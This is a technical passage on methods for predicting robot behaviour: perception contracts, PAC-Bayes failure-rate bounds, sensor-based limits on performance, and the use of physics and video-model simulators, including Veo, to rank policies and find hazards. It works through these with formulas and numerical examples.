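An assumption like this is called a perception contract. The braking theorem can include one. Mitsch and colleagues extended the theorem to a robot that knows its own position only to within a fixed distance, and the required clearance grows by that distance. With an error of up to 0.20 metres, the robot on the dry floor needs 0.61 metres of clearance instead of 0.41.

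The proof is then as rigorous as any other, and the only doubt is whether the contract holds. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) used this approach for a lane-following car and a farm robot. They replaced the vision network with a simple description of its errors, chosen so that the system would be safe if the description were correct. They considered a formal proof that the network fits the description to be well beyond current methods, so they measured how often it fits on test images.

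A single error limit for all situations has to allow for the worst of them, which can make the robot so cautious that no proof succeeds. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the limit vary with the robot's state and obtains tighter guarantees. Its case study is the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car has to get up a hill. The car's state is just its position and speed. No proof of this kind appears to cover the vision-language-action models that companies now put into robots, which have billions of parameters.

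A contract derived from test images also doesn't guarantee that the error will stay within the limit for every image. Suppose the error stays within 20 cm in 999 out of 1,000 images. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and the images it meets resemble those in the test, its error would exceed the limit about once every 100 seconds. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the robot is usually far from any wall. But a pane of glass that doesn't show up in one image probably won't show up in the next, or in any other until the robot reaches it.

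## Performance bounds over a distribution of environments

Engineers can run a robot in many rooms and count its failures even if they can't describe in equations what its camera will record there. The results support only a claim about the robot's average performance over a distribution of environments, which is weaker than a proof for every room. However, this method doesn't require engineers to specify what the rooms are like.

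Counting failures isn't quite enough, because engineers normally use the same rooms to choose the policy. If they try 50 policies in 100 rooms and keep the best one, part of its success may be luck, and it will probably do a little worse in other rooms. A generalisation bound accounts for this by putting an upper limit on the policy's average failure rate in unseen environments from the same distribution. The limit holds with a stated probability.

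### Each environment as one example

Learning theorists already had bounds of this kind for programs that label photographs. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) applied them to robots, with environments taking the place of photographs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to probability distributions over policies.

The policy produces a whole run instead of a label, and the run ends with a cost $C(\pi, e)$ between 0 and 1. The cost might be 1 if the robot hits something and 0 if it doesn't. The theory can handle the closed loop because it uses only this final cost.

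The method needs $N$ training environments drawn independently from one fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the new environment must also be drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Engineers must be able to find the cost of any policy in each training environment, by simulating the robot or running it. They don't need to know $\mathcal{D}$, because the sampled environments replace the probabilities $P(w)$ in Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's sum.

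### How large the margin is

The engineers must choose a probability distribution over the candidate policies, called the prior $P_0$, before they see the training environments. The prior doesn't have to be correct. After training, they choose a second distribution, the posterior $P$, which gives more weight to policies that did well. The robot then picks its policy at random from $P$.

Let $\hat{C}(P)$ be the average cost in the training environments and $C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)$ the true average over the whole distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

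$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le \hat{C}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{2N}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi) \ln \frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)}$$

If 50 policies are equally likely at first and the engineers choose one of them, the divergence is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. A divergence of 5 corresponds to choosing one policy from about 148. With more policies to choose from, it is easier to find one that did well by luck, so the margin has to be larger.

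The probability $\delta$ is the chance that the training environments were so unrepresentative that the bound is false, not the chance that the robot will fail on its next run.

Take $N = 1{,}000$, a divergence of 5 and $\delta = 0.01$. The logarithm is about 8.75, so the margin is $\sqrt{13.75/2{,}000}$, or about 0.083. A robot that fails in 5% of the training environments then has a true failure rate of at most 13.3%, with 99% confidence. With other values of $N$, the margin is as follows:

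| Training environments | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.251 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 |

A hundred times as many environments reduce the margin to about a ninth.

A tighter version of the bound uses a measure of how far apart two rates $p$ and $q$ are:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The true cost is then at most the largest value that satisfies

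$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{C}(P)\,\|\,C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{N}$$

For the robot that fails in 5% of 1,000 training environments, this lowers the limit from 13.3% to about 9.5%.

### Guaranteed and measured success

Majumdar and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated wheeled robot. It drove at 2.5 metres per second for five seconds among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, steering by 20 distance readings. They had 50 policies to choose from. They measured the success rate in 100,000 new environments to see how close the guarantees were to the actual success rate.

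| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The guarantees are true and, with enough environments, close to the measured rate. Adding environments tightened the guarantees but hardly improved the robot.

After training in 100 environments, a more flexible policy with ten adjustable parameters succeeded 92.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best mix of the 50 fixed policies. But its guarantee was only 77.6%, lower than the mix's, so an engineer choosing between them by their guarantees would have picked the slightly worse option.

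The next test used a simulated arm with a neural network that decided how to grasp an object. The network trained on 2,000 objects from ShapeNet, a large library of three-dimensional models. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the divergence term lifted 78.0%, with no guarantee.

In a further test on hardware, a small drone had to fly between cylinders in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guarantee of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is encouraging, but 18 successes in 20 flights are also compatible with a much lower underlying success rate. The drone also couldn't sense obstacles itself. A motion-tracking system located the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured, so the test could not show whether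 a glass wall, for example, would mislead a real sensor. Strictly, the guarantee covers only the simulated environments, and the theorem does not show that it carries over to the netted area.

### Practising on artificial mugs

A neural network has thousands of weights, and a prior chosen without much thought can leave the posterior a long way from it. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models and Real-World Data*, obtained a better prior from artificial environments:

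1. Write a program that generates environments roughly like the real ones, such as hollow cylinders in place of mugs.
2. Generate 50 sets of 50 artificial environments and train one policy on each set.
3. Give the 50 policies equal probability in the prior.
4. Use the real environments only to decide how much weight each policy gets in the posterior.

With 50 equally likely policies, the divergence can't exceed 3.9, even if each policy is a network with 14,000 parameters. The bound holds even if the artificial environments are inaccurate, but if they are poor, the policies will do badly in the real environments and the bound will be high.

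With 500 mugs from ShapeNet as the "real" environments, the guaranteed success rate for grasping was 94.6%, compared with 93% for an earlier method with the same mugs. A physical arm then lifted a mug in 29 of 30 attempts. This result is consistent with the bound, and Agarwal and colleagues consider it validation, but the attempts involved only ten different mugs, which count as ten environments in this theory.

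The improvement was larger for a simulated drone with a depth camera. Each flight consisted of up to 12 short manoeuvres, and the cost was the share of them that the drone failed to complete. With 980 training environments, the limit on the average cost fell from 29.8% to 20.9%, and the measured cost fell from 19.7% to 13.8%. With 4,480 environments, the limit fell to 16.8%. This doesn't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that the drone will get through at least 83% of new environments. A drone that crashed in every environment after completing ten of the 12 manoeuvres would have an average cost of 16.7%, which is within the limit.

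### Bounds for larger networks

Robots increasingly use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of movements. In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive a PAC-Bayes bound for these policies and base a training method on it. They report higher success rates on simulated manipulation tasks, especially with few demonstrations.

Their bound is a much weaker prediction of behaviour than the one for the wheeled robot. It limits the denoising error, which measures how well the network removes noise that researchers added to recorded movements. A policy with a small denoising error can still drop the cup, because small errors can add up in a closed loop. In one main experiment, Yeganegi and colleagues also multiplied the divergence by 0.0001 during training, so a divergence of 50,000 counted as 5. The resulting quantity is no longer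 a guarantee, though this may well be a sensible way to train a network. The bound also applies to a network with randomly drawn weights, while the robot used the average weights.

Work on language models suggests another approach. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with large models that are trained on a specific skill after general training. "Non-vacuous" means the bound is tight enough to be informative, unlike a guarantee that a robot will fail at most 100% of the time. The prior favours changes to the model that can be described briefly, so engineers can get a tight bound by compressing the change.

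The same idea might work for vision-language-action models, but it would need many environments. If engineers could describe the change in 1,000 bits, and each extra bit halved the prior probability, the divergence would be about 693. The margin would be 0.59 with 1,000 environments, which is nearly useless, and about 0.06 with 100,000. No bound of this kind appears to cover how often such a model succeeds at tasks in people's homes.

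### What an average leaves out

The guarantee gives no information about the particular room in front of the robot. The earlier robot that failed only in the hospital's three glass rooms would satisfy a 5% bound on its failure rate.

The method also needs impractically many environments to guarantee that failures are rare. Even if a robot completes all 1,000 training environments without a failure, the tighter formula with a divergence of 5 guarantees only that it fails in at most 1.4% of new ones. To guarantee fewer than one failure per million runs, the engineers would need about 19 million environments, again with no failures.

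The engineers can define the cost to reflect how bad each outcome is, but this doesn't help much. If a death counts as 1 and a scratched door as 0.001, a margin of 0.083 still allows about one death in every 12 runs. A sensible engineer would expect far fewer, but the reason would have to come from something other than the bound.

### Whether anyone can sample homes

In all these experiments, the training environments were independent because a computer drew them at random, either from a distribution the researchers had programmed or from ShapeNet. The guarantee for mugs therefore applies to mugs in ShapeNet, and it covers the mugs in a real kitchen only if ShapeNet represents them well.

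A company that wants the same guarantee for homes would have to list all the homes where its robot might work, choose from the list at random and persuade the owners to let the robot in. It can't list the homes of future customers, and owners who agree probably differ from those who refuse, perhaps in how tidy their homes are. Schiaffonati's search robots would need a random sample of buildings that are going to have a gas leak, which nobody can identify in advance.

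Hospitals are easier to list, but their rooms are not independent. Rooms in the same building tend to have the same flooring, doors and cleaning routine. Suppose 1,000 training rooms come from ten hospitals, with 100 rooms from each. The engineers can make the theorem apply by counting each hospital as one environment, with the average failure rate of its rooms as its cost. But this reduces $N$ from 1,000 to 10, which raises the margin from 0.083 to 0.76.

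*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with robot data. What a robot senses depends on where it has just been, and the data change over time as parts wear out, loads shift and people react to the robot. Sun and colleagues argue that collecting more data alone can't solve this. They recommend moving the robot so that the share of time it spends in each place matches a chosen distribution. This can make the data from one building more representative of that building, but it doesn't provide data from other buildings.

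*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) explains that there are also PAC-Bayes bounds for data that aren't independent. These bounds require the dependence to have some known structure, for instance that each observation depends only on the previous one. Such assumptions suit consecutive moments of a single run much better than they suit a group of hospitals built by the same contractor.

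### When the distribution changes

Engineers call a difference between the training environments and those in use a distribution shift. Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to cover it, on the condition that somebody can limit the size of the shift. Let $\mathcal{D}'$ be the new distribution, and suppose that $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}'\,\|\,\mathcal{D}) \le \beta$. The new average cost $C_{\mathcal{D}'}$ must then satisfy

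$$\mathrm{kl}\big(C_{\mathcal{D}'}\,\|\,C_{\mathcal{D}}\big) \le \beta$$

They tested this by increasing the obstacles' average radius by 11 cm, about 41% of the robot's radius, which gave a $\beta$ of 0.082. With 1,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate in the new distribution was 76.2%, while the measured rate was 92.0%. With 10,000 environments, the guarantee rose to 81.5%, but even unlimited training data would raise it only to about 83%, because the bound has to cover every distribution within $\beta$ of the original, including some much harder than the one tested.

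When the robot moves from a hospital where 3% of the rooms have glass walls to one where 40% do, and nothing else about the rooms changes, $\beta$ is about 0.75 and the largest failure rate the formula allows is exactly 40%, which is correct. But the engineers can work out $\beta$ only if they know the share of glass rooms in the new hospital and that nothing else is different, and from those facts they could predict the 40% without the theorem.

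If the first hospital has no glass walls, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem covers a change in how often environments occur only if each of them could have appeared in training. Engineers often worry most about environments that the training distribution never produces.

### Limits that no policy can beat

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses the same mathematics to calculate the highest success rate that any policy can reach with a given sensor. This limit holds regardless of the neural network's size or training time.

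For a single decision it depends on two quantities. One is $R^{\perp}$, the best success rate without any sensor. The other is the mutual information $I(o; s)$, which measures how much the observation reveals about the state. The best success rate with the sensor, $R^{\star}$, must satisfy

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R^{\star}\,\|\,R^{\perp}\big) \le I(o; s)$$

Suppose the earlier robot, which assigns a 10% probability to a glass wall in its way and has the same unreliable lidar, succeeds if it drives on when the way is open and takes a detour when there is glass. Without the lidar, it would always drive on and succeed 90% of the time. One lidar reading provides only about 0.012 units of information, so no program can succeed more than about 94.3% of the time. This limit is correct but somewhat too high, since the best program succeeds only 90% of the time. Even after a "blocked" reading, the way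 is more likely to be open than to contain glass, so the best program still drives on.

How much a sensor matters depends on the task. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a short track has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left, right, right brings it to the goal from every permitted starting position, so it can do very well even if its sensor reports only random numbers.

In another example, a simulated robot reads a depth sensor once and then commits to one of ten paths between six obstacles. With a sensor that measures along five rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor managed about 86%. An engineer who wants 86% can therefore stop trying to reach it with the five-ray sensor and buy the better one. The researchers calculated the 79% limit from random samples, so it holds with 95% confidence rather than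 certainty.

The theory of Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli is about as close as robotics has come to a prediction that covers every possible program, but it needs a distribution of environments and an accurate model of the sensor. It could in principle settle part of the dispute they mention over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone, but only if somebody could state the probability of each camera image in each traffic situation. The calculation also has to go through every possible sequence of actions, and ten actions over 20 steps give $10^{20}$ sequences.

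For longer tasks the limit has a further weakness. It measures how much the sensor could reveal if the robot acted without looking, in which case the robot might end up almost anywhere. A robot that steers well stays close to where it should be, so each reading has less left to reveal. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, use this to obtain a tighter limit:

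1. Suppose that some policy achieves an average cost of $J$.
2. A low cost is possible only if the robot stays near its target, which limits how much information the sensor can provide.
3. That amount of information implies a minimum cost, $\Phi(J)$.
4. The value at which $J = \Phi(J)$ is a cost that no policy can go below.

In a simple problem where the best possible cost is known, this limit reached over 80% of that cost at moderate sensor noise. In a simulated car-tracking task, the limit was informative at every noise level, whereas the version that ignores steering gave no useful information. The limit also allows continuous actions and unbounded costs, which the earlier theory did not. However, it assumes that sensor errors follow a bell curve, which poorly describes the error when a lidar beam passes through glass.

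## Prediction by simulators and learned video models

Majumdar and colleagues trained their policies mostly in simulated environments, because nobody can try out dozens of policies in thousands of real rooms. How far such results apply to a real robot depends on the simulator. A perfect simulator would itself be the predictive theory $T$, since it would predict the behaviour of any robot, given its policy and the room. Existing simulators leave a sim-to-real gap, the difference between what a robot does in simulation and in the world.

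Physics engines calculate how objects move and collide. Video models, which are newer, generate what the robot's cameras would show after each action. Engineers can run the robot's actual policy in a closed loop with either one, so they can test a neural network without analysing it. Most recent studies concern robot arms that pick things up from a table, the task on which vision-language-action models have made the most progress.

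### Calculating contact and light

Unlike the simulator that Kyriacou and colleagues built from recordings of one arena, a physics engine can simulate a room that no robot has entered, as long as somebody can describe the room. The description includes the shape, mass and friction of each object and the position of each lamp. The simulator then repeats these steps:

1. Draw the images that the robot's cameras would record.
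2. Pass the images to the policy, which returns an action.
3. Calculate the forces from the motors, gravity and any contact between objects.
4. Move everything forward by a few milliseconds, and go back to step 3 until the next image is due.

Contact is especially hard to get right. Suppose that a gripper's two fingers each press on a bottle of mass $m$ with force $F$, and that the friction coefficient between finger and bottle is $\mu$. With $g$ for the acceleration due to gravity, the gripper can hold the bottle only if

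$$2\mu F \ge mg$$

A two-finger gripper that presses each finger with a force of 10 newtons can hold about 1 kg if the friction coefficient is 0.5. If the simulator uses that value but the real coefficient is 0.3, the gripper can hold only about 0.6 kg, so an 800-gram bottle that stays put in simulation will slip in reality. Hardly anyone knows the friction coefficient of a bottle. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate the mass and friction of a few household objects.

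Their physics engine, MuJoCo, approximates contact in a way that lets a held object gradually slide out of the grip. They prevented this by making the simulator attach an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it. But this rule also suppresses the slips that happen to real robots, so the simulator can hardly predict that the robot will drop something.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, name lighting and surface textures as further sources of the gap. They adjusted the lights in their own simulator to maximise the policy's success rate, which assumes that any failure is due to the lighting.

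Some of the gap between simulated and real results comes from randomness in the policy, not from physics or light. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers, so it can succeed once and fail once from the same position. Badithela and colleagues therefore used the same random seed in simulation as on the robot. For each real run, they also averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around the real one.

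### Generating what the cameras would show

A video model doesn't calculate forces. It has learned from a great many videos, including recordings of robots, and it generates the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's next action:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim M(\hat{o}_0, \ldots, \hat{o}_t, a_t)$$

The model $M$ replaces both $f_r$, which gives the next state, and $h_r$, which gives the sensor readings. The policy reacts to the generated image, the model generates the next one, and at the end a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. Nobody has to measure friction or build three-dimensional models, so this method is attractive for cloth and liquids, which physics engines handle badly.

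But nothing in a video model guarantees that objects keep existing. In one test of a model from Google, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Other errors affect the result directly. *DreamTrue* (2026), which compares video models with a physics simulator, reports that some models showed the robot completing tasks after its grasp had failed. This happened most often with policies that rarely succeeded, making them look better than they were.

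Many policies also need the positions of the arm's joints as input, which a video doesn't supply. An easy solution is to assume that the arm moved as commanded, but then the joint positions don't show when something has blocked it. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts the joint positions along with the images.

Both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier for the robot than they were in reality, while the Google model made them harder. Engineers therefore can't correct every video model's predictions by subtracting the same amount.

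### Eight policies inside Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) retrained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings so that it would follow a sequence of arm movements and show the scene from four cameras at once. The team used the retrained model to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

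They used two measures of agreement. Let $x_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $y_i$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator can mislead someone who has to choose a policy:

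$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \; |x_i - x_j| \, v_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Misordering two policies that are almost equally good therefore receives only a small penalty.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and a simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The correlation is 0.91. The simulator swaps the last two policies, which differ by five points, so the MMRV is only 0.033. Both numbers look excellent, even though every prediction is 20 to 30 points too low.

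Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that video models are useful for ranking policies even though their predicted rates don't always match the real ones.

The team then used an image editor to change the scenes. They put a coloured cloth in the picture, added an irrelevant soft toy, or added an unfamiliar object and told the robot to handle that instead. Veo simulated what would happen, and the team built the same scenes in the laboratory to check its predictions. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that small and large toys would matter least, the cloth more and a new object most. The real trials confirmed this broad order. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06.

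These results are good, but they rest on only four kinds of change. With four points, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 14% of the time. An MMRV of 0.06 could also result from Veo ranking two kinds of change in the wrong order when their real success rates differed by 12 points. Veo again predicted success rates that were too low. Comparing policies was hardest with new objects, because all the policies did badly.

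### Accidents that came true

The Gemini Robotics Team also used Veo for red teaming, or looking for situations where a system behaves badly. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and ran the best policy in them. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block next to it, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

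Finding possible accidents is probably the best current use for a video model, because the predictions don't have to be reliable. If Veo predicts an accident that wouldn't really happen, engineers lose an afternoon checking it, while a correct prediction lets them find a hazard without endangering anyone. The paper gives examples but not the share of predicted accidents that came true, though a modest share would be enough for this purpose.

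A search that finds no accidents is much weaker evidence. Veo still has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and an eight-second video can't show a mistake that takes a minute to develop.

### Simulators that choose the wrong policy

Ranking policies is easier than predicting their success rates, but simulators sometimes get the ranking wrong too. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three physics-based simulators with a real robot arm. The researchers tested five policies on up to nine tasks, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs, varying the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects.

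When the scene looked different, the best policy on the real arm was GR00T N1.7, followed by π0.5, π0, GR00T N1.6 and π0-FAST. A simulator called VLA-Arena put GR00T N1.7 fourth and π0-FAST second. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. If $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks, then

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{5 \times 24} = 0$$

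VLA-Arena's ranking was therefore no better than a random one for changes in appearance, but it was perfect for changes in wording. REALM, the best of the three simulators, averaged 0.70 over the four kinds of change. The real ranking is uncertain too, since it came from only five runs per task, or about 45 per policy for each kind of change. With so few runs, two policies that each succeed about half the time could differ by ten percentage points by chance.

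REALM's average rose to 0.875 after the researchers briefly trained the policies in it. Ten demonstrations per task worked best, while 20 made the simulator's results less accurate about which changes do the most harm. But the researchers chose the number by comparing results with the same real trials, so it may not be the best for other robots.

Nishizawa and colleagues reconstructed three real scenes from video and compared two policies on three tasks in each. Their simulator ranked the policies correctly in eight of the nine cases, but its predicted success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth case, the real robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials (40%) with one policy and 7 of 20 (35%) with the other, while the simulator predicted 37.5% and 73.75%. An engineer who trusted the simulator would have expected a large improvement from changing to the second policy, although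 the two performed about equally well on the real robot.

They also damaged the reconstructed scenes on purpose. The robot's task was to put a roll of tape into a box, which doesn't involve the ceiling, but its wrist cameras have very wide lenses that keep the ceiling in view. In one scene, cutting a hole in the ceiling changed the two policies' results from 15 and 14 successes in 80 simulated runs to 1 and 9. This reversed their ranking, and the new difference was large enough to look statistically significant.

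Video models can make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to the robot. They usually refine each image over several steps, and using fewer steps saves computing time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) finds that some models using only two steps rank the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots.

### The right score for the wrong reason

X2Real is a set of 44 simulated tasks from X Square Robot, a company that also makes policies. To match the simulated arm to the real one, the company recorded the real arm's movements, replayed the same commands in simulation and adjusted two settings of the simulated controller until the paths agreed to within millimetres (X Square Robot, 2026, *X2Real Technical Report*). One setting determines how strongly the motors pull the arm towards its target, and the other how strongly they damp its motion.

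The company then built simulated copies of eight real tasks and tested a policy that had not been trained on simulated data. Across all eight, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.74 for the success rate and 0.84 for a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. On the five easier tasks, these correlations were 0.96 and 0.99. Because the company tested only one policy, the comparison shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are difficult, but not which policies are better.

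The three remaining tasks required precision, and the simulator predicted them badly. The real robot put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of trials, while the simulated robot never did. When the simulated robot misplaced the glasses, their legs sometimes folded, and the policy couldn't recover. The simulated arm followed the right path to within millimetres, so the mismatch presumably came from the simulated contact or images. X Square Robot warns that the controller settings that best reproduce a path may not be best for tasks with a lot of contact.

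Similar success rates can hide different behaviour. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one typically needed many attempts, ten in one example. That difference would matter to an engineer who needed to know how often the gripper strikes the table.

The highest correlations for video models also need careful interpretation. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, but its model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance and only had to predict their effects. If the real robot missed a cup and reached for it again, the second reach was already in the sequence. No such sequence exists when forecasting behaviour in a new room, because the robot hasn't acted there yet. ProWorld's correlation of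 0.95 comes from a closed loop, but from only three policies and four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) covers a wider range of policies and reports a correlation of 0.88.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

A simulator that is wrong by a steady amount is still useful if somebody measures the amount. Badithela and colleagues turned this idea into a method called SureSim, which estimates a policy's average performance over an environment distribution. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

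1. Draw $n$ environments at random, run the real robot in each and simulate the same $n$ runs.
2. Simulate the robot in a much larger number $N$ of further environments from the same distribution.
3. Take the average result of the further simulations and add the average difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs.

If $Y_i$ is a real result and $\tilde{Y}_i$ the simulated one, the estimate is

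$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} \tilde{Y}_j + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(Y_i - \tilde{Y}_i\big)$$

For example, if the robot succeeds in 60% of the further simulations, and its success rate across the pairs is 10 percentage points higher in reality than in simulation, the estimate is 70%. This correction would remove a steady bias like Veo's.

Whether the estimate is also more precise than one from the real trials alone depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the paired real and simulated results. For a single policy, $\rho$ measures whether the policy fails in the same environments in simulation as on the real robot, which makes it different from the correlation in the Veo study. A simulator may rank eight policies perfectly and still be useless for predicting in which rooms one of them will fail.

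Suppose that the robot succeeds 70% of the time both in reality and in simulation. Each result then has a variance $\sigma^2$ of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With 50 real trials and no simulation, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/50}$, or about 0.065. With 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulations, it falls to about 0.043 if the correlation is 0.8, the same as with 111 real trials. If the correlation is 0.3, it rises to about 0.078, the same as with about 35 real trials. The real and simulated results disagree in about 8% of the pairs at a correlation of 0.8 and about 29% at 0.3, where the correction adds more noise than the simulations remove. In this example, the simulations reduce the standard error only if the correlation is above about 0.53.

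Engineers can avoid the loss by giving the simulations a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} \tilde{Y}_j - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{Y}_i \right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the previous formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. When real and simulated results have the same variance, the best weight is $\rho/(1 + n/N)$.

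| Correlation in the pairs | Real trials only | Unweighted correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.093 | 0.065 |

With the best weight, a poor simulator doesn't make the estimate worse, but it barely improves it. The engineers have to estimate that weight, usually from the same 50 pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested an established weighted method and found that its confidence intervals could become less trustworthy as the number of simulations grew. SureSim uses no weights, and its intervals contain the true average with the stated probability even when there are few real trials.

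More simulations soon stop helping, because the second term under the square root depends only on the real trials. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a million simulations would lower the standard error only from 0.043 to 0.041.

### Measured savings

Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects as well. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7. With 60 objects tested both on the arm and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than hardware alone for the same precision. With a version of π0, a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was just over 20%.

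The saving disappeared when π0 started from only the three easier positions. The real arm's average score there was 0.98 out of 1, and the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator couldn't predict the few remaining failures, and the real-minus-simulated differences varied about twice as much as the real scores. This is a problem for certification because a company would presumably want to certify a robot that rarely fails, and on this evidence simulation would save the company no trials.

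The guarantee also requires all the environments to come from the same distribution, but the environments in these experiments didn't quite meet this condition. The simulations in the pairs used digital models that software generated from a single picture of each real object. The further simulations used objects from an online library, because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists. In the more successful π0 test, the simulated arm scored 0.82 on the models of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects, so the library objects were probably a little harder. The correction can't remove this difference because it compares real and simulated results only for the real objects. Applied to the average scores, the simple formula gives 0.777, about five points below the real average of 0.825.

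*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction with a simulator that reconstructs real scenes. A company that wants a corrected estimate for homes must still run the real trials in a random sample of homes.

### Scenes that nobody has checked

Suppose a hospital compares two delivery robots in a simulator that models glass as plaster. In rooms with plaster walls, the first robot, which relies on lidar alone, completes 98% of its trips. The second also has ultrasonic sensors, which detect glass, but it is more hesitant and completes 95%. The simulator predicts both rates exactly and ranks the robots correctly for these rooms. In a building with glass walls, the lidar-only robot drives into them, but the simulator still predicts 98% and ranks it first. No number of further tests in plaster rooms would reveal the error.

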